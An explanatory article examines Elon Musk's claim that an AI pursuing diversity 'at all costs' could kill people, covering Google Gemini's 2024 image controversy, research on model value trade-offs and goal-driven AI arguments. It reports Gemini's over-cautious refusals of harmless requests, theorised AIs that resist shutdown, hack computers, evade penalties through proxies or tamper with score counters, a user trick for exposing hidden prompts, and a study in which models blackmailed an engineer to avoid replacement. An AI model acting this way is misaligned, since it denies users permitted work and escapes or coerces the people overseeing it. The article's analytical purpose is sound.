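# Elon Musk's claim that an AI pursuing diversity "at all costs" could kill people

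## What Musk wrote, and the Gemini affair that prompted it

On 15 March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns the social network X, warned on X that an AI "programmed to push for diversity at all costs" would do whatever it could to bring diversity about, "potentially even killing people". He gave one example, Google's chatbot, with the words "as Google Gemini was". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says 'Woke AI' Like Google Gemini Can Be Deadly* reproduces the full post with its date, and Geo News' *Elon Musk makes big revelation about Google's AI Gemini* (2024) has the same wording.

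Three weeks before the post, Google had switched off Gemini's ability to make pictures of people. The chatbot had been drawing Black Nazi soldiers and Black Founding Fathers, and users complained that it would not draw white people when they asked.

Musk combined an engineering argument with a political complaint. The engineering argument is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. People who work on alignment have long worried about a system that puts one goal above everything else, because it would accept any harm to reach that goal. The political complaint is about "woke AI", a label that Musk and other critics use for systems they think companies train to favour progressive views on issues such as race and gender. Snopes quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of "woke" as "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and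 issues", but Musk uses the word as an accusation. He has tweeted many times about a "woke mind virus" that he thinks could "destroy civilization".

### The exact words and the paraphrases

Musk presented the post as a clarification. An unnamed friend had suggested that he explain "the nature of the danger of woke AI, especially forced diversity". He had already been calling woke AI deadly for more than a year, and in this post he tried to explain how it would kill people.

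The sentence that follows is a conditional, but the phrase "as Google Gemini was" also makes it a charge against a product that people were using. Musk therefore committed himself to two claims, that Google built Gemini to pursue diversity "at all costs" and that an AI programmed this way "will do whatever it can to cause that outcome", with killing as a possible means. The word "potentially" qualifies only the part about killing. The phrase "whatever it can" also limits the claim, because a chatbot that answers questions and draws pictures can do rather little.

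Within a day, press paraphrases had dropped some of Musk's qualifications. Sengupta's (2024) headline, *Elon Musk Says 'Woke AI' Could 'Potentially' Kill People*, kept "potentially" but left out the condition "at all costs", though the article quotes the post correctly. Benzinga's headline also presented woke AI in general as deadly. The shorter paraphrase "woke AI will kill people" drops both qualifications. Omitting "at all costs" is the more serious error because the mechanism Musk describes depends on it. A chatbot that merely leans progressive, or that habitually adds variety to its pictures, does not meet his condition. Still, given what Musk wrote about Gemini, his defenders cannot say that he was only speaking hypothetically.

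A smaller error appears in Benzinga's follow-up article the next month, *Elon Musk Warns AI's Potential To Lie For Political Correctness Poses Threat*, which reports that Musk's post named Adobe's image generator Firefly alongside Gemini. The 15 March post names only Gemini.

### The Gemini affair, February to August 2024

The Gemini affair took place in February 2024, and Musk wrote his post in the middle of March. On 1 February, Google announced image generation for its chatbot, then called Bard (Google, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, 2024). Bard became Gemini soon afterwards. The new feature used an image model called Imagen 2 and could draw people.

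The embarrassing pictures began to spread on Wednesday 21 February, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). They showed Black Nazi soldiers and groups of American Founding Fathers with a range of skin tones, though the real ones were white. Gizmodo's *Google Pauses Gemini’s Image Generator After It Was Accused of Being Racist* also lists Vikings and a Black medieval British king. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) mentions a female pope, and gay couples when users asked for straight ones.

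Some users had the opposite problem and could not get Gemini to depict white people at all. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* cites the technology newsletter Stratechery's observation that the chatbot seemed to refuse every request for images of white men, and traces the problem to a step in which Gemini rewrote users' requests. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Morris (2024) includes a post by a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to make Gemini acknowledge that white people exist.

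Google apologised on X that same Wednesday for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised to improve them immediately. On Thursday 22 February it paused the generation of all images of people. On Friday Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published a longer apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He admitted that Google had tuned the feature (adjusted how the finished model tends to respond) to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range makes no sense, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. "This wasn't what we intended," he wrote. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the chatbot's failures "completely unacceptable" in a letter whose authenticity the company confirmed to Fortune (2024) the following week.

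By the Thursday, Musk was calling both Gemini and OpenAI "woke" and "racist", as Morris reported. He described Gemini as "insane, racist, anti-civilizational programming", a phrase Fortune (2024) quoted again in March. He also posted that a company that says "don't be evil", Google's old motto, was pretty much guaranteed to be evil. On Sunday 25 February he called it "extremely alarming" that Gemini would be at the heart of every Google product. In the same post, quoted by the Daily Dot, he wrote that a senior Google executive had called him a second time and now expected the fix to take a few months. Three days later he called Gemini "super racist and sexist", according to a wire report in the Eastern Mirror (2024).

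None of those February posts is about an AI killing anybody. In the closest, a 22 February post quoted in SlashGear's *Elon Musk Escalates His War With Google After Latest AI Accusations*, Musk wrote, "The woke mind virus is killing Western Civilization." He went on to accuse Google's search results, Facebook, Instagram and Wikipedia of the same thing. But he was describing a set of attitudes destroying a culture. Three weeks later, he raised the idea that an AI might kill people to make the world more diverse.

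Musk also competed with Google. In July 2023 he had announced his own AI company, xAI, with the stated aim of working out "the true nature of the universe" (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which Musk promoted during the Gemini affair as the chatbot that pursues truth. His commercial interest is a reason to check his description of Gemini against other evidence, but it does not make his argument wrong, and his dislike of "woke" culture is older than xAI.

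Google kept the feature off for six months. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the company announced on 28 August 2024 that images of people would return over the following days with a new model, Imagen 3. Paying subscribers would get them first, in English. Google's *New in Gemini* cites technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It rules out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors.

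By 15 March the picture feature had been out of service for three weeks, which fits Musk's past tense, "was". But he may have meant more than the pictures. In February he had also attacked Gemini's written answers, including one about whether to misgender a celebrity (refer to her as the wrong gender) to prevent a nuclear war. Google had not switched off the chatbot that gave those answers.

### Earlier and later versions of the claim

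Musk has made versions of the claim at least six times. They differ in the goal he gives the AI and in who, if anyone, dies.

Musk's earliest related statement dates from December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he tweeted that the danger of training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was "deadly". The tweet did not mention diversity or explain how a chatbot's lie would kill. In *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI*, Perrigo (2023) objected that Musk was confusing the tendency of language models to assert falsehoods with the largely separate work that companies do to make those models less racist and sexist. That objection seems right about the 2022 tweet, since a model can be courteous about race and accurate, or offensive and wrong. Musk later had a better case with Gemini, where an effort to avoid bias did produce false pictures.

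For a while, his more general fear of AI was separate from this. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that AI could destroy civilisation and that the probability, however small one thought it was, was "non-trivial". He also called for a regulator. He does not mention politics in the passage Sengupta quotes.

Musk's March 2024 post combined the two and added the missing mechanism, a programmed goal that outweighs everything else. Around the same time, he also replied to screenshots of Gemini's answer on misgendering and nuclear war, calling the answer "concerning for now" and adding that as AI gained power "it may become deadly". That reply is milder than the post and arguably a better guide to what he meant, since it places the danger in a more powerful future system.

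In April 2024 Musk made the link between AI-generated pictures and killing people explicit. AI would be very dangerous, he wrote, "if powerful, but trained to lie to be politically correct". He asked readers to imagine that an AI, "instead of merely rendering forced 'diverse' images", decided to make them true in reality, "potentially killing millions of people to achieve diversity goals". This is the clearest written statement of the argument. It makes power an explicit condition, which the March post had only implied with the words "whatever it can", and it connects the complaint about lying to the complaint about diversity. It also exposes the biggest jump in the reasoning, from a system's tendency to put variety into pictures to a goal concerning the world's population.

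In May 2024 Musk returned to the theme at Viva Technology, a technology fair in Paris. In *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI*, written for the conservative site NewsBusters, Perkins (2024) summarised him as warning that the big technology companies might put "political correctness" ahead of "truth". This widened his charge from the one product named in his March post to the industry. He shared the recording again that September and said the matter was still a "major concern".

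The next version of Musk's argument appears in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*, an entry in an automatic index of politicians' remarks on video. The clip is undated but labelled as episode 2281 of Joe Rogan's podcast, which Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* dates to 28 February 2025, when Musk was a senior adviser to President Trump. This version added a particular group of victims. If someone programmed an AI so that "the only acceptable outcome is a diverse outcome", it might decide that there were "too many white guys in power" and "just execute them". The transcript is machine-made and does not mark who is speaking, so the wording is approximate, although PolitiQuote credits the passage to Musk. In the same conversation, he said that an AI that ranked misgendering as the worst thing possible might "annihilate all humans" to make sure it never happened again.

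He returned to both examples on Rogan's podcast on 31 October 2025. *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI* (Smart, 2025) quotes the passage at length. Musk asked Rogan to suppose ("Let's say") that somebody had told an AI that diversity is the most important thing, and that the AI then became "omnipotent". He reasoned that if the AI required everyone to be diverse, no straight white men could remain, "and so then you and I get executed by the AI". The headline omits the supposition, much as the March 2024 headlines had omitted the "if".

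The meaning of "diversity" changed between Musk's March 2024 post and his 2025 scenario. In the ordinary sense, and in the complaint about Gemini's pictures, diversity describes a group whose members differ, so a crowd with some straight white men is more diverse than a crowd with none. Musk's 2025 scenario works only if the AI treats diversity as something each person either has or lacks, and counts straight white men as lacking it. A badly specified goal could define diversity that way, and Gemini's reported refusals to draw white men make this reading somewhat more plausible, but it is an extra assumption that the March 2024 post did not contain.

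By 2026 Musk was describing the danger more broadly. In August of that year, he told the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI models would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control. He argued that SpaceX's own AI division therefore had to build the technology before anyone else did. Landymore (2026), relaying a report from *The Information* in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found this reasoning senseless because it is hard to see what coming first would achieve if nobody can keep control. The remarks, as Landymore gives them, do not mention diversity, and the predicted loss of control would apply to Grok as much as to Gemini.

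## Whether Gemini put diversity above everything else

With the phrase "as Google Gemini was", Musk makes a factual claim that Google had programmed its chatbot to push for diversity at all costs. Engineers can make a system favour diversity in several ways, but his argument applies only if the system puts diversity above everything else.

The simplest way to make an image generator show more diverse people is to add an instruction. Software adds words such as "diverse" or a list of ethnicities to the user's request, and the image model follows the longer request. If the company deletes the added words, the effect disappears.

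Tuning creates a tendency instead. Trainers show a finished model the kind of answer they want, or reward it for giving one, until it tends to answer that way without any words added to the prompt. The tendency can also appear where the trainers never wanted it.

An objective is a quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase. A system with an objective will try another route when the usual one fails, rather than just repeat a habit. An objective pursued "at all costs" would also override accuracy, the user's wishes and Google's other rules whenever they conflicted with it. The claim that Gemini pursued diversity this way is fairly easy to test by looking for cases in which it put something else first.

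### A request for a medieval king

Suppose a user in February 2024 asked Gemini for a picture of a medieval English king. As far as outsiders have pieced it together, the request went through four steps:

1. The user typed the request into the chat window without mentioning ethnicity.
2. A language model recognised that the user wanted a picture and rewrote the request, adding detail and a range of ethnicities.
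3. Imagen 2, the image model, drew what the rewritten request described.
4. Software checked the result against Google's safety rules, and Gemini showed it to the user, who did not normally see the rewritten text.

Google confirmed part of this. In his apology, Raghavan named Imagen 2 and acknowledged that Google had tuned the image feature to show a range of people, which he said users might want in pictures of football players or dog walkers. He did not mention rewriting prompts.

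The evidence for the rewriting step comes mostly from users. McKay reports in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, published a way to expose Gemini's hidden image instructions about two weeks before the pause. He found that Gemini explicitly added different ethnicities to users' requests. Others found that if they ended a request with "with a sign that says", the picture would include a sign showing whatever Gemini had added. One user's example was a "historically accurate medieval English king" whose sign read "black african". Know Your Meme describes a screenshot in which Gemini offered a user a text description with the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none.

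Chatbots sometimes make things up when users ask about their hidden instructions, so none of these would be conclusive alone, but they came from different tricks and agree with each other. Google does not seem to have treated the practice as a secret, since Platformer advertised a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts".

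Solana gives the most detailed description in *Google's Culture of Fear*, which relies on unnamed Google employees and is openly hostile to the company. According to the article, a second, smaller language model existed only to rewrite image requests. Google had trained it on examples written by a third model, which worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, a Black woman holding a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. If this is right, Gemini's push for diversity was both an instruction and a trained tendency, because Google had tuned one model to write instructions for another.

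A small test also suggests that the problem arose before requests reached the image model. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reports that ImageFX, another Google tool that uses Imagen 2 but doesn't pass requests through Gemini first, produced historically accurate pictures when asked for people from medieval England. One journalist's handful of requests cannot rule out other differences between the two tools. Still, if Imagen 2 had caused the problem, it should have appeared in ImageFX as well.

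OpenAI adopted this kind of rewriting before Google. According to McKay, it announced in 2022 that its image generator DALL-E would vary the race and gender of the people it drew when a request did not specify them. Platformer gives two ordinary reasons for companies to do this. Image models reproduce the stereotypes in their training pictures, and a chatbot may have users all over the world whose requests often don't indicate whom they expect to see.

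Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested a later version, DALL-E 3, and could see how it rewrote their requests. "A group of rich people" became a "diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the twenty resulting pictures showed some variety of skin tone. When they asked for "rich people", without "a group of", the rewritten request no longer included "diverse" and the pictures lost most of their variety. Twenty requests for "a successful person" produced twenty pictures of people who appeared to be white, male and young. DALL-E is a different product, and Gemini's rewriting was evidently much heavier-handed, but the tests show that such an instruction can be shallow, since dropping three words turned it off and the system did nothing to restore the diversity.

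### Google's explanation and its critics

In his apology, Raghavan blamed the model's tuning and its excessive caution. The tuning would explain the images of Nazi soldiers and medieval kings, and the caution would explain why some users could not get a picture of a white person.

His account of the refusals is weaker than the rest of his explanation. General over-caution should have produced refusals for every ethnicity, but Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported that requests for a "glamour shot" of a couple worked when users specified Chinese, Jewish or South African people and failed when they specified white people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called Google's reply "highly disingenuous". He thought Google took no responsibility for the refusals and did not explain how they came about or how it could have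 missed them.

Mowshowitz has a point, because whatever caused the lopsided refusals must have affected some requests more than others. Presumably something in the tuning had led the model to treat "white" as a warning sign, but Raghavan did not say what. Pichai conceded more in his letter to staff, admitting that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias", according to the text reproduced in Slashdot's *Google CEO Calls AI Tool's Controversial Responses 'Completely Unacceptable'*.

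People also disagree about why Google released the feature in that state. Former employees interviewed for *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) blamed a corporate culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. One of Solana's sources estimated that "half of our engineering hours" went on diversity, and others told him that the Gemini team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, instead told Platformer he thought the problem was solvable but laborious, and that the people working on it at Google probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time they had.

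Haste seems to explain the failure better than ideology does. Ideology may explain why Google wanted varied pictures, but nobody at Google stood to gain from pictures of Black Nazis, and a few more weeks of testing would surely have included a historical request. If colleagues did warn the team, that fits a rushed company at least as well as an ideological one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* similarly distinguishes prioritising diversity, which was a decision, from getting history wrong, which no one wanted. It calls the result "specification gaming", a researchers' term for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. The term is a little grand for what looks like a model following a badly written instruction literally.

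This dispute matters less to Musk's premise than it seems to. How a team spends half its working hours reflects its priorities, but a team can care a great deal about diversity without building software that has diversity as its goal.

Other rules did override diversity in the software. By Solana's account, the system rejected requests that broke Google's safety policy, such as those for pictures of real people, even when the rewriting had added a range of ethnicities. The screenshot described by Know Your Meme seems to show this. When the user asked for a picture of the founders of the company Fairchild Semiconductor, Gemini declined, citing "policy restrictions", and the added diversity appeared only in the text it offered instead.

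### The nuclear war question

The other evidence Musk cited was a written answer from Gemini. On 24 February 2024, an X user called The Rabbit Hole posted Gemini's response to the question "Is it okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse?" Jenner is a prominent transgender woman. The response, as reproduced in The New American, began, "No, one should not misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse."

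The rest of the answer attracted less attention. Gemini called the question complex and weighed the hurt of misgendering against the "immense suffering" of a nuclear war. It described the decision as personal, with "no right or wrong answer", according to Brussels Signal's *Users keep attacking Google AI-tool, now over its text-only results* (2024). Jenner herself said she would rather be misgendered.

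Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* quotes Musk as saying the exchange "clearly illustrates the point" for anyone wondering how an AI in charge of the world could go wrong. Gemini's answer is weak evidence of an objective because it was only a stated preference, meaning a model's answer when asked what it would choose. Still, the answer was absurd, and it understandably alarmed people.

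Gemini contradicted itself within one reply. If preventing misgendering had been its overriding goal, it would not have said there was "no right or wrong answer". The reply looks more like the result of two conflicting tuned habits, a flat rule against misgendering and a tendency to call every contentious question complex. The same tendency left Gemini unable to say whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society. Such answers are weak evidence of Gemini's values, since taken literally they would mean it saw no difference in harm between the two.

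The answer also sacrificed nothing, because Gemini was only producing text and had no missiles to stop. The question was about courtesy to a transgender person, which is a separate matter from the mix of people in a picture or a population.

Musk's own chatbot, Grok, also answered no when the fact-checker Robert Graham asked it the question, and added "or for any other reason", the Daily Dot reported. Other users got longer answers from Grok that still opposed misgendering. xAI is unlikely to have programmed Grok to rank pronouns above human survival, so the question probably does not detect an overriding goal.

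### How models trade off lives

Researchers have since put large numbers of such choices to language models and looked for a pattern. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, asked 23 models which they preferred, and allowed only the replies "A" and "B". They presented the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first. They then fitted each outcome with a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the chance that the model picks x over y is

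P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two equally attractive outcomes give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as the gap between them widens. For large models the fitted numbers predicted the choices well. The largest went in circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1% of the time.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, and fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, for each country. They calculated the exchange rate between two countries from the numbers of people at which the curves gave equal utility. By this measure, the exchange rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

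The logarithm can exaggerate a mild preference. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. If a model's choices depend little on how many people it saves, a is small, so even a slight preference for one nationality produces an enormous ratio.

In October 2025 the writer Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models and asked about race, sex and immigration status. In the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, saving a white person from terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a Black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's answers gave the other racial groups almost equal value but white people only a twentieth as much, and the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were similar. Most models also favoured women over men, GPT-5 Mini by 4.35 to 1. Only xAI's Grok 4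 Fast gave roughly equal value to people regardless of race or sex. Arctotherium believed xAI had done this deliberately, but was guessing.

These are probably the best figures Musk could cite, and they appeared in the same month that he told Rogan about an AI executing straight white men. But a model that places South Asians above white people is ranking groups, and a system that acted on that ranking would not be aiming for diversity. The figures also don't point to Google's politics in particular, since the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave almost the same results as GPT-5. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models develop similar values because their training texts overlap.

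Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that forcing a choice had helped create the ranking of nationalities. They gave GPT-4o every pairing of the eleven countries from the earlier study, in both directions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in 100% of comparisons.

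The lean is still real. GPT-4o has presumably been tuned to answer that all lives are equal, but consistently picking the same side when forced to choose does show a lean of some sort. It looks more like a tie-breaker than a conviction that one life is worth ten.

The task in which a question is asked also changes the results. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, asking every question on its own and then within four tasks (writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script). The broad ranking of 50 outcomes held up, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the finer trade-offs did not. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another, and for about one pair in twenty the factor was 38 or more, averaged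 across the models. These are ratios of utilities, not of lives, so they can't be used directly to correct the ten-to-one figure. Still, a goal that overrides all others should not depend on what the model is asked to write.

Even a stable ranking may not drive behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They repeated the forced choices with seven models, and the resulting rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, in a mock competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality, from either the top or the bottom of that model's ranking.

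If the rankings worked like goals, the models should have written better when promised outcomes they favoured. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the entries written for favoured outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

Writing quality is a narrow test, and the models did produce worse work when the promised outcome was plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier research in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but those answers are still stated preferences.

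None of these experiments tested the February 2024 version of Gemini, so they cannot show how it would have ranked people's lives. The evidence about that version points to words added to prompts and uneven refusals. Musk would have been roughly right if he had written that Google programmed Gemini to push for diversity clumsily, even where it made no sense. No evidence supports "at all costs", and the requests that Google's safety rules blocked are evidence against it.

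## Whether an AI with one overriding goal would kill to reach it

The other half of Musk's claim is conditional and does not depend on what Google built. If an AI did put diversity above everything else, would it kill people? The argument that it might has four premises:

1. The system has an overriding goal.
2. It chooses whichever available action serves that goal best.
3. In some situations, that action is killing people.
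4. In at least one of those situations, the system is able to carry the killing out.

If all four conditions are true and such a situation arises, the system will kill someone. Musk expresses the condition about the goal with "at all costs", the one about the choice of action with "whatever it can", and the one about ability with "if powerful", a phrase from April 2024.

The claim about killing holds only if killing people would achieve the AI's goal better than recruiting them, persuading them, or falsifying the records.

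### Paperclips, chess, spam and strawberries

This argument predates Musk's claim, and its best-known version comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that its "sole goal" could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. If well-meaning programmers gave it such a goal by mistake, it might turn the whole Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

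Presumably nobody would survive the paperclip machine's conversion of the planet, but Bostrom did not write that it would kill people. In a separate passage, he wrote that any superintelligence protecting its top goal "could kill off all other agents", but could also persuade them to behave differently or block their interference. He did not think a single top goal was dangerous in itself. He recommended making friendliness a superintelligence's top goal, because a system that cared about people above all would have no reason to stop caring about them.

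Five years later, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm (Omohundro, 2008). He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it tries to stop anyone who would do so. It also breaks into other people's computers to improve its game. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

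He later summarized each drive in a sentence in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The sentences all have the same form: if your goal is to play good chess and something helps you play better, you should do it. They don't mention how doing it might affect anyone else. In the talk, he said explicitly that a system with almost any goal would want more resources and would not "particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them.

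To explain why an advanced system would choose its actions this way, Omohundro borrowed the expected utility theorem from economics. A utility function U assigns every outcome its utility, and the system chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P is the probability the system assigns to each one. According to Omohundro, an agent that does not act as if it follows this rule can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive between them forever, spending money and gaining nothing.

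This supports the premise that the system takes the best action for its goal, but not that it has a single overriding goal. The utility function U can include as many considerations as its designers like, including the lives of bystanders. Omohundro said that realistic situations involve conflicting goals, and gave the example of a robot weighing chess against checkers.

Musk was using the argument by 2014. On 8 October that year, at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco, he told the writer Walter Isaacson that he worried about a machine "involved in recursive self-improvement", or repeatedly redesigning itself to become more capable. He said the effect would be very bad if its utility function was detrimental to humanity. IBTimes' *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Could Delete Humans Like Spam Email* quotes his example of a function that is "just something like getting rid of e-mail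 spam", where the machine works out that the best way to do this "is getting rid of humans".

A reporter added the word "function" to the printed quotation, and the sentence is incomplete, but its meaning is clear. Musk was describing a program that redesigns itself. Fortune's headline, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014), dropped that condition, as a headline did again in 2024, and made the danger sound like ordinary email software.

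Musk gave the strawberry example in 2017, when he spoke to Maureen Dowd for a *Vanity Fair* article. The wording that usually circulates is a paraphrase by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, from an essay for BuzzFeed later that year, as Kottke's *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech* shows. In Chiang's version, an AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself and might decide that the best way to maximise its output is to "destroy civilization" and turn the Earth's entire surface into strawberry fields. O'Reilly reproduces the same sentence but credits it to the columnist Matt Levine.

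The machines in these examples kill people for different reasons. The paperclip and strawberry machines do so only because people occupy land the machines could use. The spam machine kills people because they send spam, and Musk's diversity machine kills them because they are what it counts. The diversity example is simpler in one way, since the AI only has to find removing people easier than adding them and doesn't need a use for the whole planet.

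### A worked example

Suppose a group has eight members of type A and two of type B, and an AI's goal is to balance the two types. Its score is the smaller number divided by the larger, so the score starts at 2/8, or 0.25, and reaches 1 when the numbers are equal. The designers want quick results, so they subtract 0.01 for every month the job takes.

The AI can add six people of type B, which takes six months, or remove six people of type A, which takes one month. The last column of the table shows what happens if the designers also subtract 1 for each person harmed.

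| Plan | Resulting group | Months | Score without a harm penalty | Score with a harm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 A, 2 B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Add six of type B | 8 A, 8 B | 6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Remove six of type A | 2 A, 2 B | 1 | 0.99 | −5.01 |

Without the harm penalty, removal scores highest, by 0.05. The AI chooses it because it mildly prefers finishing early and nothing in its score counts against removing people, not because it hates type A. With the penalty, removal scores 0.99 − 6 = −5.01, far worse than doing nothing.

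Even a small penalty is enough here, because removal becomes the worse option once the penalty exceeds 0.05/6, or about 0.008, per person harmed. But a fixed penalty may not be enough for an AI with a broader goal. Suppose the AI adds up its scores over a thousand such groups, and one official is preventing it from balancing all of them. Killing the official would gain up to 0.75 per group, or 750 in total, for a penalty of 1. "At all costs" describes the extreme case, in which no penalty is large enough.

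Where the designers put the penalty also matters. A system has no reason to evade a penalty that is part of its own score, since avoiding harm is then one of the things it is trying to do, but it may have reason to evade a barrier outside the score. Omohundro warned that an intelligent system would treat barriers to improving itself as problems to work around, for example by building "proxy agents" to make the changes it could not make itself. Similarly, a diversity machine that lost points only for harm it did directly could hire someone else to cause the harm.

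The same arithmetic applies to goals other than diversity. An AI told to end spam could spend six months writing better filters or one month removing the people who send it. An AI told to maximize profit could spend six months making a product safe or one month selling it as it is. An AI whose only goal was truth might choose between a slow study of a poison using computer models and a quick one using people. In each case, the AI would choose the harmful plan if it was faster and nobody had subtracted anything for the harm.

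Chiang replied to Musk that single-minded machines that lack remorse and could destroy the world already exist, and "we just call them corporations". Salon (2017) quotes his view that Silicon Valley's capitalists had imagined "a devil in their own image". He meant this as an attack on the technology industry, but the comparison also illustrates the role of penalties. Companies that pursue profit face laws, lawsuits and employees who refuse to go along, and when those restraints are weak, some companies do hurt people.

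Under this score, the plan in Musk's 2025 scenario would be worse than doing nothing, because removing all eight members of type A leaves a balance of 0.

The AI might also find an easier way to raise its score than removing people. Omohundro considered a chess robot whose goal is to increase a stored count of games won, and pointed out that it could change the count without playing. An AI with a similar goal for diversity would edit the personnel database, which takes seconds and harms nobody. Killing would help only if the goal concerned the actual people, which Musk's April 2024 version assumed without explanation.

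### Whether "at all costs" assumes the conclusion

Musk's conclusion is almost built into his condition. A powerful AI that values only diversity places no value on human lives, so it might take some. Someone could accept his claim without learning anything about any real product.

The argument still matters because designers can create such a system without deciding that lives are worthless. In the worked example, they only forgot a term. Such omissions are easy to make, since few people would think to write "do not kill anyone" into the specification of a strawberry picker, and both Bostrom and Omohundro were warning about them.

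A better objection is that most software does not work this way. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, disputes the assumption that a system's goal will always justify the means. Chess programs pursue only victory, but they choose only among legal moves, so attacking the opponent is never an option. A spam filter likewise chooses only between the inbox and the junk folder. Such programs can have an overriding goal and still be safe, because they cannot choose to kill.

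That reply works less well for systems that can write and run their own programs, send messages and use the internet. No one can list all their options in advance, so safety depends much more on what the systems give weight to.

### Models trained on many considerations

Companies train today's chatbots for several aims at once, including being helpful, truthful and polite and refusing dangerous requests, and a model's answer is usually a compromise among them. Bostrom made a similar point about people, whose "competing drives" often leave them without any identifiable top goal. Even in the February 2024 version of Gemini, Google's safety rules took priority over the added diversity. This mix of aims is a good reason to doubt that any current model has an overriding goal.

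It does not guarantee that a model will put concern for people ahead of its task when the two conflict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers into simulated workplaces and gave them reasons to misbehave. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

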